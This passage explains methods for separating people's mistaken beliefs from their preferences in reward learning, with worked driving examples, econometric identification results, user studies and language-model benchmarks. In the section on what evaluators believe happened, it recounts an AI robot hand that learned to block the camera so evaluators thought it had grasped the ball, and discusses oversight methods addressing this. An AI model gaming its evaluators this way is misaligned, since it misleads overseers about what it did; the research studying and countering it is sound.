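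Suppose someone climbs a hill for the view. A clear view is worth 10 more than a cloudy one, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the climber believes the chance of a clear view is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the climb is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 more to them. An extra reward of 3.6 for the climbing itself would have the same effect. Such a substitute always exists, so Wei and colleagues add a prior.

With the prior, the estimator looks for the T_H and R_H that maximise the average of

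log π_H(a | s) + λ log T_H(s′ | s, a),

where λ expresses how accurate the AI expects the person's beliefs to be.

In a small experiment that shows this effect, a simulated expert crossed a 5-by-5 grid to a goal in the corner, and each estimator's learned reward was expressed as the probability that each square was the goal. With λ at 0.001, a setting that Wei and colleagues compare to Herman and colleagues' method, the estimator gave the true goal a probability of 0.21. With λ at 0.5 it gave 0.43, and with λ at 10 it gave 0.41. An estimator that fixed the dynamics before learning the reward gave 0.36. When λ was small, the estimated dynamics also included many diagonal moves, which the grid did not allow. These tended to point towards the goal, so the estimator had explained part of the expert's behaviour as a false belief that such shortcuts were possible.

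The prior is much less helpful when the person's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the AI has records of 1,000 trips in the fast lane, 10 of which ended in accidents. All the pairs on the equal-choice curve have the same likelihood, so only the prior distinguishes them. The prior is highest at a believed chance of 0.01, however small λ is, so the most probable driver has correct beliefs and an accident reward of −900. λ affects only the AI's confidence in this estimate. With λ at 0.01, the prior makes a believed chance of 0.01 about twice as probable as one of 0.10, and with λ at 1, it practically rules out 0.10.

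Using only the trips that the driver has experienced would not help. If all 6 of the driver's fast trips ended safely, the belief that best predicts those outcomes is that accidents never happen. The estimated chance of an accident would drift towards zero, and the estimated accident cost would keep growing.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train machines from limited data, and a large λ has the useful side effect of making the learner avoid actions that nobody has tried. The believed dynamics must then match the recorded transitions but remain free where there are no records, and the estimator fills those gaps with dynamics that make the learner's own plans look as bad as possible. This protects well against errors in a learned model, but the estimated T_H can be pessimistic about untried actions for reasons unrelated to the person, so an AI that read it as a record of the driver's fears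 would be misled.

The benchmark tests used three simulated robots and three sets of transition data for each, with 10 expert demonstrations. At least one of the team's two algorithms beat all the earlier methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. An existing method did clearly better in the remaining setting, probably because the transition data there covered little of what the expert did. The algorithm that solves the full problem usually did better than a simplified version, but its training was less stable.

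These scores measure how well the trained robot performed, not whether the method recovered anyone's beliefs. The learner also planned with the estimated dynamics, so it needed them to be accurate. An AI with its own T_A doesn't need accurate dynamics from the estimate, and learning the person's errors is more useful to it.

A prior that favours accurate beliefs is most plausible for someone who has practised a task for years and quickly sees the results of each action. It is much less plausible for beliefs about rare events, such as accidents, or about actions the person avoids. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

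### How a changing future can separate beliefs from rewards

A different approach uses changes in behaviour over time. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, prove that choices can identify both beliefs and rewards under certain conditions.

To see how this is possible, suppose a driver leases a car for five days and makes one trip a day. An accident ends the lease and has no other cost, so an early accident loses more future trips than a late one. A trip in the slow lane is safe and worth 6, and the discount factor is 0.9. Driver A gets 8 from a trip in the fast lane but believes that each one has a 0.10 chance of an accident. Driver B believes that the chance is 0.01 but gets only 5.94 from the trip. With a temperature of 1, they take the fast lane this often:

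| Day | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% |
| 5 | 88% | 49% |

On the first day, the AI cannot tell the drivers apart. But A is mostly avoiding the loss of future trips, which shrinks as the lease runs out, while B has a constant, weaker preference for the fast lane.

The AI can calculate the believed accident chance, p, from the frequencies. Let qₜ be the frequency of the slow lane on day t, ℓₜ the logarithm of the ratio of the fast lane's frequency to qₜ, and Vₜ the value of still having the car on day t.

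1. The log ratio equals the difference between the action values, so ℓₜ = (fast reward − slow reward) − 0.9 p Vₜ₊₁.
2. The rewards are the same every day and cancel when the AI looks at changes. This leaves ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ = −0.9 p (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ).
3. The Boltzmann formula also gives Vₜ = slow reward + 0.9 Vₜ₊₁ − log qₜ. The slow reward cancels in the same way, so Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ = 0.9 (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) − (log qₜ − log qₜ₋₁).
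4. Combining the last two equations removes the unknown values:

ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ₋₂ = 0.9 (ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + 0.9 p (log qₜ − log qₜ₋₁).

Only p is unknown. Over A's first three days, ℓ rises by 0.426 and then by 0.504, and log q falls by 0.303 between the second day and the third. The equation becomes 0.426 = 0.9 × 0.504 − 0.9 × 0.303 p, which gives p = 0.10. This calculation doesn't use the reward for the fast lane, which the AI can now work out.

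The calculation is very sensitive to noise, though. If the AI recorded the fast lane on 55 per cent of second days instead of 54, it would get p = −0.19, which is impossible. An and colleagues therefore search for the beliefs and rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, instead of using such formulas.

### The conditions of the theorem

In the general version, matrices take the place of p and the log ratios. The theorem needs the following:

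- The AI knows the discount factor and the distribution of the influences that it cannot see.
- The person's beliefs and rewards stay the same over time.
- The AI already knows what the person expects from one action in at least one state.
- The AI knows the reward of one action in every state, usually by setting it to zero.
- The choices change over time because the problem has an end, or there is an extra state variable whose dynamics the person and the AI both know.

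The third condition is necessary because the choices depend only on differences between beliefs. If someone came to think that a particular next state was 5 percentage points more likely after every action in every state, their choices would not change. When one belief is known, the differences determine the others. In the lease example, the AI knew that the driver considered the slow lane safe.

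With J states, An and colleagues need choices from 2J consecutive periods, or from J + 1 if they know the person's beliefs about one action in every state. The lease has two states, with and without the car, so three days were enough. The observed periods need not include the last one, but fewer are enough if they do.

The usual normalisation sets one action's reward to zero. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimates of the other rewards are wrong too.

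A rank condition must also hold, so that the data contain enough independent information. For two actions, the matrix of differences between their believed transition probabilities must be invertible. In the lease example, this means the driver must believe the two lanes differ in safety. Otherwise the future would not affect the choice, and the choice frequencies would be the same every day. The matrix of changes in the log ratios must also be invertible, which the AI can check in the data.

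If the problem has no end, the choices in a given state never change over time, and every term in the equation above is zero. An and colleagues then rely on the extra state variable, which could be a toll on the fast lane that varies from day to day in a way the driver understands. The toll must vary independently of everything else, affect the reward linearly, and take at least two more values than there are other states. The AI must also know the driver's beliefs about one lane in every state. Because each extra unit of toll lowers the immediate reward by the same amount, any curve in the log ratio as the toll rises must come from what today's toll implies about the future, and the shape of that curve depends on the driver's beliefs.

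### Simulations and an application to women's work

An and colleagues tested the joint method on simulated people who chose between two actions in three states. The true rewards for one action were −2, 0.4 and 2.1. When the people had mistaken beliefs, a method that assumed rational expectations estimated −2.53, 0.24 and 2.56 from the choices of 2,500 people. The errors were about as large with 300 people, so more data did not remove them. The joint method estimated −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13.

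The beliefs were much harder to estimate. With 2,500 people, the standard error for one of the believed probabilities was still 0.39, too large for the estimate to be of much use. The method could therefore work well for an AI that only needs the person's rewards, but it might not for one meant to tell the person which of their beliefs are wrong.

The application used American survey data on 1,767 women aged 39 to 60. Each year, a household decided whether the wife would work, given its income and how it expected that income to change. The model assumed that the decisions ended at 60 and that all households had the same beliefs. It also assumed that households with a high income and a working wife had correct beliefs, which provided the known belief that the theorem requires.

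The estimates for households in which the wife did not work were as follows:

| Income now | Income next year | Estimated belief | Recorded frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 39.4% | 74.7% |
| Low | Medium | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| Low | High | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium | Low | 24.3% | 6.9% |
| Medium | Medium | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Medium | High | 20.1% | 1.1% |
| High | Low | 45.0% | 0.7% |
| High | Medium | 30.5% | 23.7% |
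| High | High | 24.5% | 75.6% |

According to these figures, poorer households were far too optimistic and richer ones far too pessimistic. An and colleagues then simulated what would happen if everyone had correct beliefs. At age 55, the share of women working would rise from 45.9 to 47.5 per cent in low-income households and from 63.0 to 64.6 per cent in medium-income ones, but fall from 65.0 to 61.2 per cent in high-income ones. In the journal version, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) also conclude that workers do not have rational expectations about their income.

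Some of the estimated beliefs seem implausible. It seems unlikely that high-income households believed their income had a 45 per cent chance of falling below $17,000 within a year if the wife did not work, when this happened to fewer than 1 in 100. It is also odd that the same households were exactly right about what would happen if she did work.

A likely reason is the assumption that preferences stay the same from age 39 to 60. Health, family duties and the wish to retire all change over those years. The model doesn't include these changes, so it attributes their effects on work to beliefs about income and the approach of the final year. With a high income, the estimated reward for working was 0.44 under the joint method and 0.63 under rational expectations, but the standard errors were 0.16 and 0.24, so the two methods might not disagree about this reward.

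An AI with a single human partner would also have trouble getting enough data. An and colleagues could calculate how often women worked at each age because they had data on many women. One driver makes only one choice on the second day of a lease, so the AI would need records of many leases, or of many drivers with the same beliefs and preferences. An and colleagues extend the theorem to a population with several types of people, but this requires more data from each person.

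The assumption of constant preferences is also doubtful at work. Someone near the end of a shift may take more risks both because less is at stake and because they are tired. The toll version may suit an AI better, since it could show its partner a number that changes in a known way, such as the charge left in a battery. It is also reasonable to assume that people know what at least one simple action does. But the AI would still have to assume that the number affects the reward linearly, and it would need enough data to measure a slight curve in how the person's choices vary with that number.

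### Beliefs about other agents and about information

People who work with an AI can also be wrong about what the AI will do. Economists have studied a similar problem with competing companies. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method that identifies a company's payoffs together with its beliefs about its rivals. The method needs a variable that affects a rival's payoff but not the company's own, and reliable estimates of the company's beliefs at two values of that variable. In one application, the estimates showed that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and assuming they were correct made the effects of competition look much weaker than they were.

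For the car that can brake in an emergency, the AI would need to know what the driver expects of the brakes in two situations. The AI could realistically know this if the driver had seen the system work many times in both.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers one-off choices by people who can get more information at a cost and whose initial beliefs may be wrong. In the simplest case, where unseen differences between people play no role, choices identify the cost of information and part of the utility function, whatever the initial beliefs are. If the observer does not know those beliefs, the paper can identify only certain features of the rest of the utility function. The choices also reveal the beliefs, but only once the observer knows the whole utility function.

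### Ratings from people with mistaken beliefs

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements of the AI's behaviour instead of from people's own actions. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* that this does not avoid the problem, because people's beliefs about the environment can affect their feedback too.

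*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) had already proposed a joint estimator for this setting. People rate a robot's behaviour, and from these ratings the method infers both their reward function and their beliefs about how the robot works. The exact Bayesian posterior is too complicated to compute, so the method uses variational inference, which approximates it with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions.

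Gong and Zhang tested the method in a simulation and with real users whose beliefs about the robot were biased by its appearance. The method recovered the users' true preferences, whereas methods that assume correct beliefs could get them completely wrong. This evidence is more relevant to a human partner than results with simulated robots, because real people held the mistaken beliefs.

How much ratings help depends on what people rate. If the driver rates a plan to take the fast lane, the rating combines the believed accident chance with the accident cost, just as the choice of lane does. Every pair of chance and cost on the equal-choice curve would give the same rating. If the driver instead rates one trip that ended safely and another that ended in an accident, the outcomes are known, so the ratings can show how bad an accident would be whatever the driver believes about its chance.

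## Separating beliefs from preferences with further evidence

The AI can estimate the driver's beliefs first by watching the driver in a task whose rewards the AI already knows, so that only beliefs are left to explain the driver's choices. Ratings of known outcomes can instead let the AI find the accident cost first.

### A game with known points

Suppose the driver plays a driving game with the same two lanes. Arriving by the fast lane scores 10 points, a crash there scores −40, and the slow lane gives a sure 6. The AI wants to tell apart two drivers from the equal-choice curve. The mistaken driver believes that the accident chance is 0.10 and has an accident cost of 81. The fearful driver correctly believes that it is 0.01 and has an accident cost of 900. On the road they behave identically, but in the game a crash costs both of them 40 points:

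| Driver | Believed chance | Value of the fast lane in the game | Probability of choosing the slow lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.10 | 5 | 0.731 |
| Fearful | 0.01 | 9.5 | 0.029 |

A single choice of the slow lane therefore favours the mistaken driver by about 25 to 1. If the AI considered the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that the driver is mistaken rises to 0.96. A choice of the fast lane is weaker evidence, favouring the fearful driver by 3.6 to 1.

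After many rounds, the AI can calculate the belief directly. The fast lane is worth 10 − 50p points to someone who believes the chance is p, so the logarithm of the ratio of slow to fast choices is 50p − 4. If the driver takes the slow lane 73.1 per cent of the time, this logarithm is 1 and p is 0.10. The equal-choice curve then gives an accident cost of 81.

The penalty for a crash has to be one that makes the two drivers likely to choose differently. If it were only 1 point, both would nearly always take the fast lane, and even a rare choice of the slow lane would favour the mistaken driver by only 2.6 to 1.

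The calculation assumes that the driver's beliefs carry over from the road to the game, and that the driver values points as the game scores them. A driver who overestimates the danger of real roads might assume that the game is safer, and would then play like the fearful driver. If the fearful driver hated even a pretend crash as much as losing 490 points, the fast lane would be worth 5 to them, and they would play exactly like the mistaken driver. A player who hardly cares about the points causes a milder problem. At a temperature of 5, a choice of the slow lane favours the mistaken driver by only 1.7 to 1, so the AI needs more rounds.

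### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The AI learns T_H by watching a person perform several tasks whose rewards it knows. It then holds T_H fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks. The AI must also know the true dynamics or learn them separately.

Let Rᵢ be the known reward function of task i. The method looks for the T_H and the action values Qᵢ that maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions,

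Σᵢ Σₜ log πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ),

subject to the soft Bellman equation for every task, with Rᵢ as the reward function.

Each task has its own action values because its rewards differ, but all tasks share the same T_H. The method adjusts the action values and the beliefs together, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of any violation of the equation. This avoids solving the equation again for every guess about the beliefs. When there are too many states to check, the method applies the penalty to a random sample of them.

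With only one task, the method can fail even though the reward is known. Suppose someone is trying to reach a target on a grid. The AI can explain any button they press by assuming they expected it to take them straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues suggest two remedies.

One way to separate beliefs from preferences is to use several tasks. If the person presses the same button in the same square when the target is somewhere else, they can't have expected the button to lead straight to both targets. The more targets the AI has seen them aim for, the fewer such explanations fit their choices.

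The other remedy is a prior that Reddy and colleagues call action intent. It assumes that the person expects each action to do what some action really does:

T_H(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T*(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a).

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s expects the effect of action b. On a grid with 49 squares and 4 buttons, an unrestricted T_H has 9,408 free probabilities, while f has 588.

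This prior suits a person who has mixed up the controls, but it rules out the driver's mistake. The true accident chance is 0.01 in the fast lane and zero in the slow lane, so no mixture of the two can give the driver's believed chance of 0.10. An AI that used action intent to model the driver could not find the error, however many tasks it observed.

### Results with simulated people

The first simulations used a 7-by-7 grid on which any square could be the target, giving 49 tasks. Reddy and colleagues simulated one person who confused the four buttons in the same way on every square and another whose confusion varied from square to square, recording 1,000 attempts per task. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. Action intent helped with the consistent confusion but had mixed effects with the varying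 confusion.

In another simulation, the person used arrow keys to steer a moving point to a target. The person believed that the keys controlled velocity, so that releasing them would stop the point. The keys actually controlled acceleration, so the person kept overshooting. The method correctly recovered this belief and did not change the parameters that the person had right.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether the learned beliefs help to infer an unknown reward function. On the grid with confused buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed that the person knew what the buttons did. With the learned T_H, it recovered accurate rewards. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimates rewards and beliefs simultaneously, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues' own method can also run with unknown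 rewards, but they found that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn.

The two-stage approach had more information by design, because it was given the rewards in the first set of tasks. An AI can often get such information easily by asking a person to do something specific and watching how they do it.

### Helping someone whose beliefs are wrong

Once the AI has an estimate of T_H, it can help without knowing the reward function of the new task. When the person takes action a_H, the AI works out where they expected it to lead, and then carries out the action whose real effect is closest:

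a = argmin_b KL( T_H(· | s, a_H) ‖ T*(· | s, b) ).

If someone presses "left" expecting to go left, but that button really moves them down, the AI executes whichever button really moves them left.

This corrects mistakes about how to reach an outcome, but not about which outcome is worth reaching. The driver who takes the slow lane expects to arrive safely and does, so the AI would find nothing to correct, even though the driver is in the wrong lane because of a false belief about the other one. To help this driver, the AI has to infer the reward function and plan with it.

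Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who played Lunar Lander. The player uses two side thrusters and a main engine to land between two flags, which can be in any of nine places. Seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, control the physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and estimated which of them the players seemed to assume. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The players' actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game.

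Each person played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, and the order varied between people. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The lander moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions per minute rather than 18, which helped them keep it stable. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions was 5.25 with assistance and 2.75 without.

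These results show that the estimate was useful, but not that it measured what the player believed. A player who knows the physics perfectly but reacts late will also fire the engine too late. The same late thrust would look better timed in a slower game, where the delay would matter less. The 100 candidates differed only in their physics, and none included a reaction time, so any delay could only be fitted as a belief about the game.

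Reddy and colleagues assisted each player with a model fitted to earlier players' games, and then confirmed that the player's own games gave the same model. The models would match if all the players shared a misconception about the game, but also if they were all too slow for it. The researchers mention that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much computation.

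To test whether players have false beliefs about how the lander moves, one could pause the game and ask them where it will be two seconds later. If they predict this correctly, the problem is more likely to be their reactions or their planning. The distinction matters mainly if the AI explains mistakes rather than only steadying the lander, because a player can correct a false belief about gravity once someone points it out, but can't correct slow reactions that way.

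*Learning an internal dynamics model from control demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) had studied how a monkey controlled a device through signals from its brain, and had explicitly modelled the delay before feedback reaches the brain. Its method works only for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, whereas Reddy and colleagues' method allows any form for either. Another forerunner is *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2015). In this line of work, a program infers a student's misconceptions from how they play an educational game and uses them to choose hints. It selects from a fixed list of misconceptions, which is easier than estimating a continuous T_H but misses any error that isn't on the list.

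### Observing the person in several environments

The AI may be able to vary the surroundings instead of the rewards. Suppose it knows that the slow lane is worth 6 but doesn't know the reward x for a safe arrival in the fast lane or the reward y for an accident. It watches the driver on two roads. On the first, the driver believes that the accident chance is 0.10, and on the second, 0.02. The driver's choices show that the fast lane is worth 0.9 on the first road and 8.18 on the second:

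0.90x + 0.10y = 0.9,

0.98x + 0.02y = 8.18.

The only solution is x = 10 and y = −81. Either road alone would leave a whole line of possible rewards.

The same approach works in larger problems. In any environment, Shehab and colleagues' formula gives a matching reward function for every value function V. If two environments share a reward function, the formula must give the same reward in both for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. Adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the rest of the reward function is identified if the equations have rank 2|S| − 1, which is 19 here. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement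 learning* (2021) proves a similar result and concludes that two environments are typically enough.

Some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, and demonstrations take time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the AI choose where to watch the person next. The AI first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in at least one environment. They prove that after the first phase, the loss from using the estimated rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

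In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. Villin and colleagues also let each method learn from 100 demonstrations in 10 very unequal environments and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn, and 0.244 when it learned from only one environment.

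All of these results require the AI to know what the person believes about each environment. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally under the true dynamics in every environment. In the road example, suppose the AI assumed that the driver knew the true accident risk of 0.01 on the first road. The first equation would become 0.99x + 0.01y = 0.9, and the solution would be x = −6.38 and y = 722. The AI would conclude that the driver dislikes arriving safely and strongly prefers to have an accident.

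The maze experiment has the same weakness. Active selection often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert knew the goals were out of reach and moved around at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. A person who didn't notice the walls would head for a goal and get stuck, and the AI might infer that they liked the dead end. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, but the extra error grows in proportion to how much reward the expert loses, so the guarantee is weakest for the most mistaken people.

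A third road would expose the driver's mistake. If the driver correctly believes that the accident chance there is 0.05, the fast lane is worth 5.45 to the driver, but the AI would predict 30 from its estimated rewards of −6.38 and 722. No single reward function fits all three roads under the assumed beliefs, so the AI learns that at least one of those beliefs is wrong, though not which one.

It is better to include an environment that the person knows well. Suppose the second road is the driver's daily route, so they have good reason to believe the true accident chance of 0.02. If the AI knows that a safe arrival is worth 10, it can infer an accident cost of 81 from the driver's choices on this road alone. It can then infer from their choices on the first road that they believe the accident chance there is 0.10. Like the points game, the familiar road separates the driver's beliefs from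 their preferences, but the AI doesn't need to assume that the driver cares about points.

### Asking people what they expect

The driver could also tell the AI how likely an accident is. Economists traditionally distrusted such statements and relied on choices, but Manski argued that surveys should ask people for their expectations as numerical probabilities. The AI has to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.10, and a word like "unlikely" could mean either, depending on the driver. A number selects one point on the equal-choice curve, so if the driver says 10 per cent, the accident cost is 81.

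Small probabilities are the hardest to report accurately, because people tend to round them. Suppose a driver believes that the chance of an accident is 2 per cent but says 5 per cent. The AI would infer an accident cost of 172 instead of 445 and choose the fast lane, although the slow lane is better for this driver. Asking how many accidents the driver would expect in 1,000 trips might reduce the rounding.

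People may also report one belief and act on another. A driver may repeat a figure from the news and still feel that the fast lane is far more dangerous. The AI can allow for this by treating the answer as evidence with its own error rate. For example, if 60 per cent of mistaken drivers and 6 per cent of fearful ones would say "about 10 per cent", this answer favours the mistaken driver by 10 to 1. Adding one choice of the slow lane in the game would raise the odds to about 250 to 1, if the errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent.

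Even one reported belief can sometimes be enough. The theorem by An and colleagues requires the AI to know what the person expects from one action in at least one state, and a survey question could provide this information.

### Comparisons that show the outcome

Many AI systems learn from people's choices between two short records of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that these records contain outcomes as well as actions, so people can partly judge from them whether they got what they wanted.

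For example, the AI could show the driver two records of 100 trips each. One has 99 safe arrivals and one accident in the fast lane, and the other has only trips in the slow lane. The slow record is worth 600 to both drivers. The fast record is worth 990 − 81 = 909 to the mistaken driver and 990 − 900 = 90 to the fearful one, so the mistaken driver will choose the fast record and the fearful driver the slow one. As with ratings of known outcomes, neither driver's estimate of the accident chance affects the choice. The fast record also contains accidents at their true rate, so the driver is comparing results that the AI could deliver.

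Beliefs come back in when a record stops before everything that matters has happened. Someone who compares two unfinished chess games will prefer the one they expect to win. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a record by its "bootstrapped return", the rewards in it plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

score = Σₜ R_H(sₜ, aₜ) + V_H(s_T).

The person chooses each record with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and describes the two parts of the score as realised and anticipated rewards. Beliefs about the future affect only the anticipated rewards. The AI estimates R_H and V_H as separate functions, and errors in the person's beliefs can make V_H wrong.

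An AI that ignored the second part, V_H, would mistake means for ends. In chess, it would see that people like records in which they capture the queen, and might conclude that they want the queen for its own sake. If it includes V_H, it can learn that they only want to win and expect the capture to help.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that beliefs can be separated from preferences under two conditions. Some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person must prefer one record to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the future they imagine following the second. Then, for any R_H and V_H that fit all the comparisons, R_H represents the person's preferences.

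Potential shaping does not undermine this result. Without discounting, shaping the rewards and subtracting the potential from V_H changes a record's score by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its first state. This changes comparisons between records that start in different states, so we can use those comparisons to tell whether the original or the shaped version is right.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew walls would stop the robot, while the other believed it could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The second person therefore thought every corner was close to the goal and compared records differently. The method recovered the same reward function from both people, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 15,000 comparisons. Learning was slower when the person assigned larger values to the last states,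 and faster when both records ended in the same state, because the values cancel.

Few people would make 15,000 comparisons about a grid with 25 squares, and the simulated people followed the assumed choice rule exactly. Real people may use a different rule. If they judge each action by how far it falls short of what they think is best, their comparisons depend on their beliefs at every step, and the method again attributes mistaken beliefs to the reward function. Using records with the same ending is easier, because it removes one source of error without estimating V_H.

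### What the evaluator believes happened

A person can also be wrong about what a record shows. In an early experiment with human feedback, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. It learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, and some evaluators who watched the video believed it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings, which rewarded this behavior.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the rating to the behaviour that the evaluator believes occurred. They describe behaviour by a set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that the evaluator assigns a reward R(ω) to each feature ω. If ε_ω(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature ω is present after seeing observation o, the rating is

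Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R(ω).

The AI solves for R and then applies it to the features that were really present. Suppose a video of the trick gets a rating of 10. An AI that assumed the evaluator saw what really happened would learn that holding the hand in front of the ball is worth 10. An AI that knew the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball would learn that grasping is worth 10.

The AI still learns nothing about the value of a hand that is only in front of the ball, because the evaluator never believed they were seeing that. Lang and Forré show exactly which ambiguity remains. The AI can't detect a change to R that leaves every rating the same, and such a change does harm if it alters the value of any behaviour that is actually possible. The ambiguity disappears if every possible combination of true features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed in at some point.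 In this example, adding a second camera at the side would be enough if it sometimes led the evaluator to believe, correctly, that the hand had missed.

The theory assumes that the AI already knows ε, the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. That is a strong assumption, so Lang and Forré also consider less exact models. Such a model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if its own ratings leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models but have not yet tested this.

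The evaluator in the robot-hand case is wrong about the past, while Marklund and Van Roy's evaluator is wrong about the future. A driver watching a recording could make both mistakes, by missing a near-collision in the recording and by overestimating how often near-collisions happen.

### Language models that infer mistaken beliefs

A person's request to an AI is a choice that depends on their beliefs and goals, like the choice of a lane. Someone who gets a missing-package error may ask the AI to reinstall the package, when they have already installed it but are running the program in a different environment. Reinstalling it as asked would not fix the error.

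*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 390 cases in which the user has a mistaken belief of this kind. The cases cover software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. Each model receives the user's request and what the user has observed, and sometimes up to 10 turns of earlier conversation. A second language model scores how well the first identifies the user's belief and how well its answer solves the real problem.

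The scores below are out of 100, averaged over the four areas. "Asked" means the researchers told the model to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer.

| Model | Belief, no conversation, asked | Belief, 10 turns, asked | Solution, no conversation, not asked | Solution, no conversation, asked | Solution, 10 turns, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 69 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
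| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 68 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 66 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 | 67 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 42 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 37 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

All six models gave better solutions on average when told to think about the user's beliefs. In the three models that the researchers also tested with an instruction to reason step by step, the instruction about beliefs generally helped more. In another experiment, giving models the user's true belief generally improved their answers, while giving them a belief from an unrelated case made the answers worse. Conversation helped far more than the instruction about beliefs, which suggests that models often lack evidence about the user and also fail to use the evidence they have.

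A language model wrote the users' beliefs, requests and conversations, so real users may be harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations with coding agents. About 47 per cent of the users' instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the users' goals, and the agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of these cases.

Many beliefs in BASIS are about the present state, such as which packages the user has installed. Others are about what an action will do, and so belong to T_H. In one case, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model accepted the premise and suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture, while another explained that sesame paste doesn't dissolve that way and suggested a different method.

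Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small language models to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour without anyone labelling the right answers. The model proposes several hypotheses mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, and training rewards it with

Σᵢ qᵢ [ log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ) ] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first term rewards hypotheses that make the observed actions likely, the second rewards hypotheses that are plausible in advance, and the last rewards spreading probability over several hypotheses. A planner or a larger language model supplies the likelihoods. If the model could list every hypothesis, the exact Bayesian posterior would earn the highest possible reward. The ambiguity of the equal-choice curve therefore remains, and a perfectly trained model would divide its probability among the mistaken driver, the fearful driver and everyone between them according to the prior.

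On questions about a person searching for something in a house, training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 34.8 to 77.8 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The belief questions concern where the person thinks an object is, which is a belief about the state rather than the dynamics. They can also state the goal, as in a question about what Mary probably believes if she has been trying to get a dish bowl. The model then has to infer only the belief, as in Reddy and colleagues' tasks with known rewards.

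Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people who did household tasks in a simulated flat while an AI guessed their goal and helped. With a trained model of 4 billion parameters, people finished 19.7 per cent faster than they did alone, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model before training. With Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, they finished 23.4 per cent faster, which was not a statistically significant difference from the trained model. This is good evidence that a small model can infer what real people want quickly enough to help them. The study did not test whether the model could tell an unusual goal from a mistaken belief.

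## When people do not choose the best action even given their beliefs

The methods so far assume that people choose well given what they believe, apart from random slips. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, for example by looking only a short way ahead. An AI that leaves these mistakes out of its model will wrongly attribute them to the person's beliefs or preferences.

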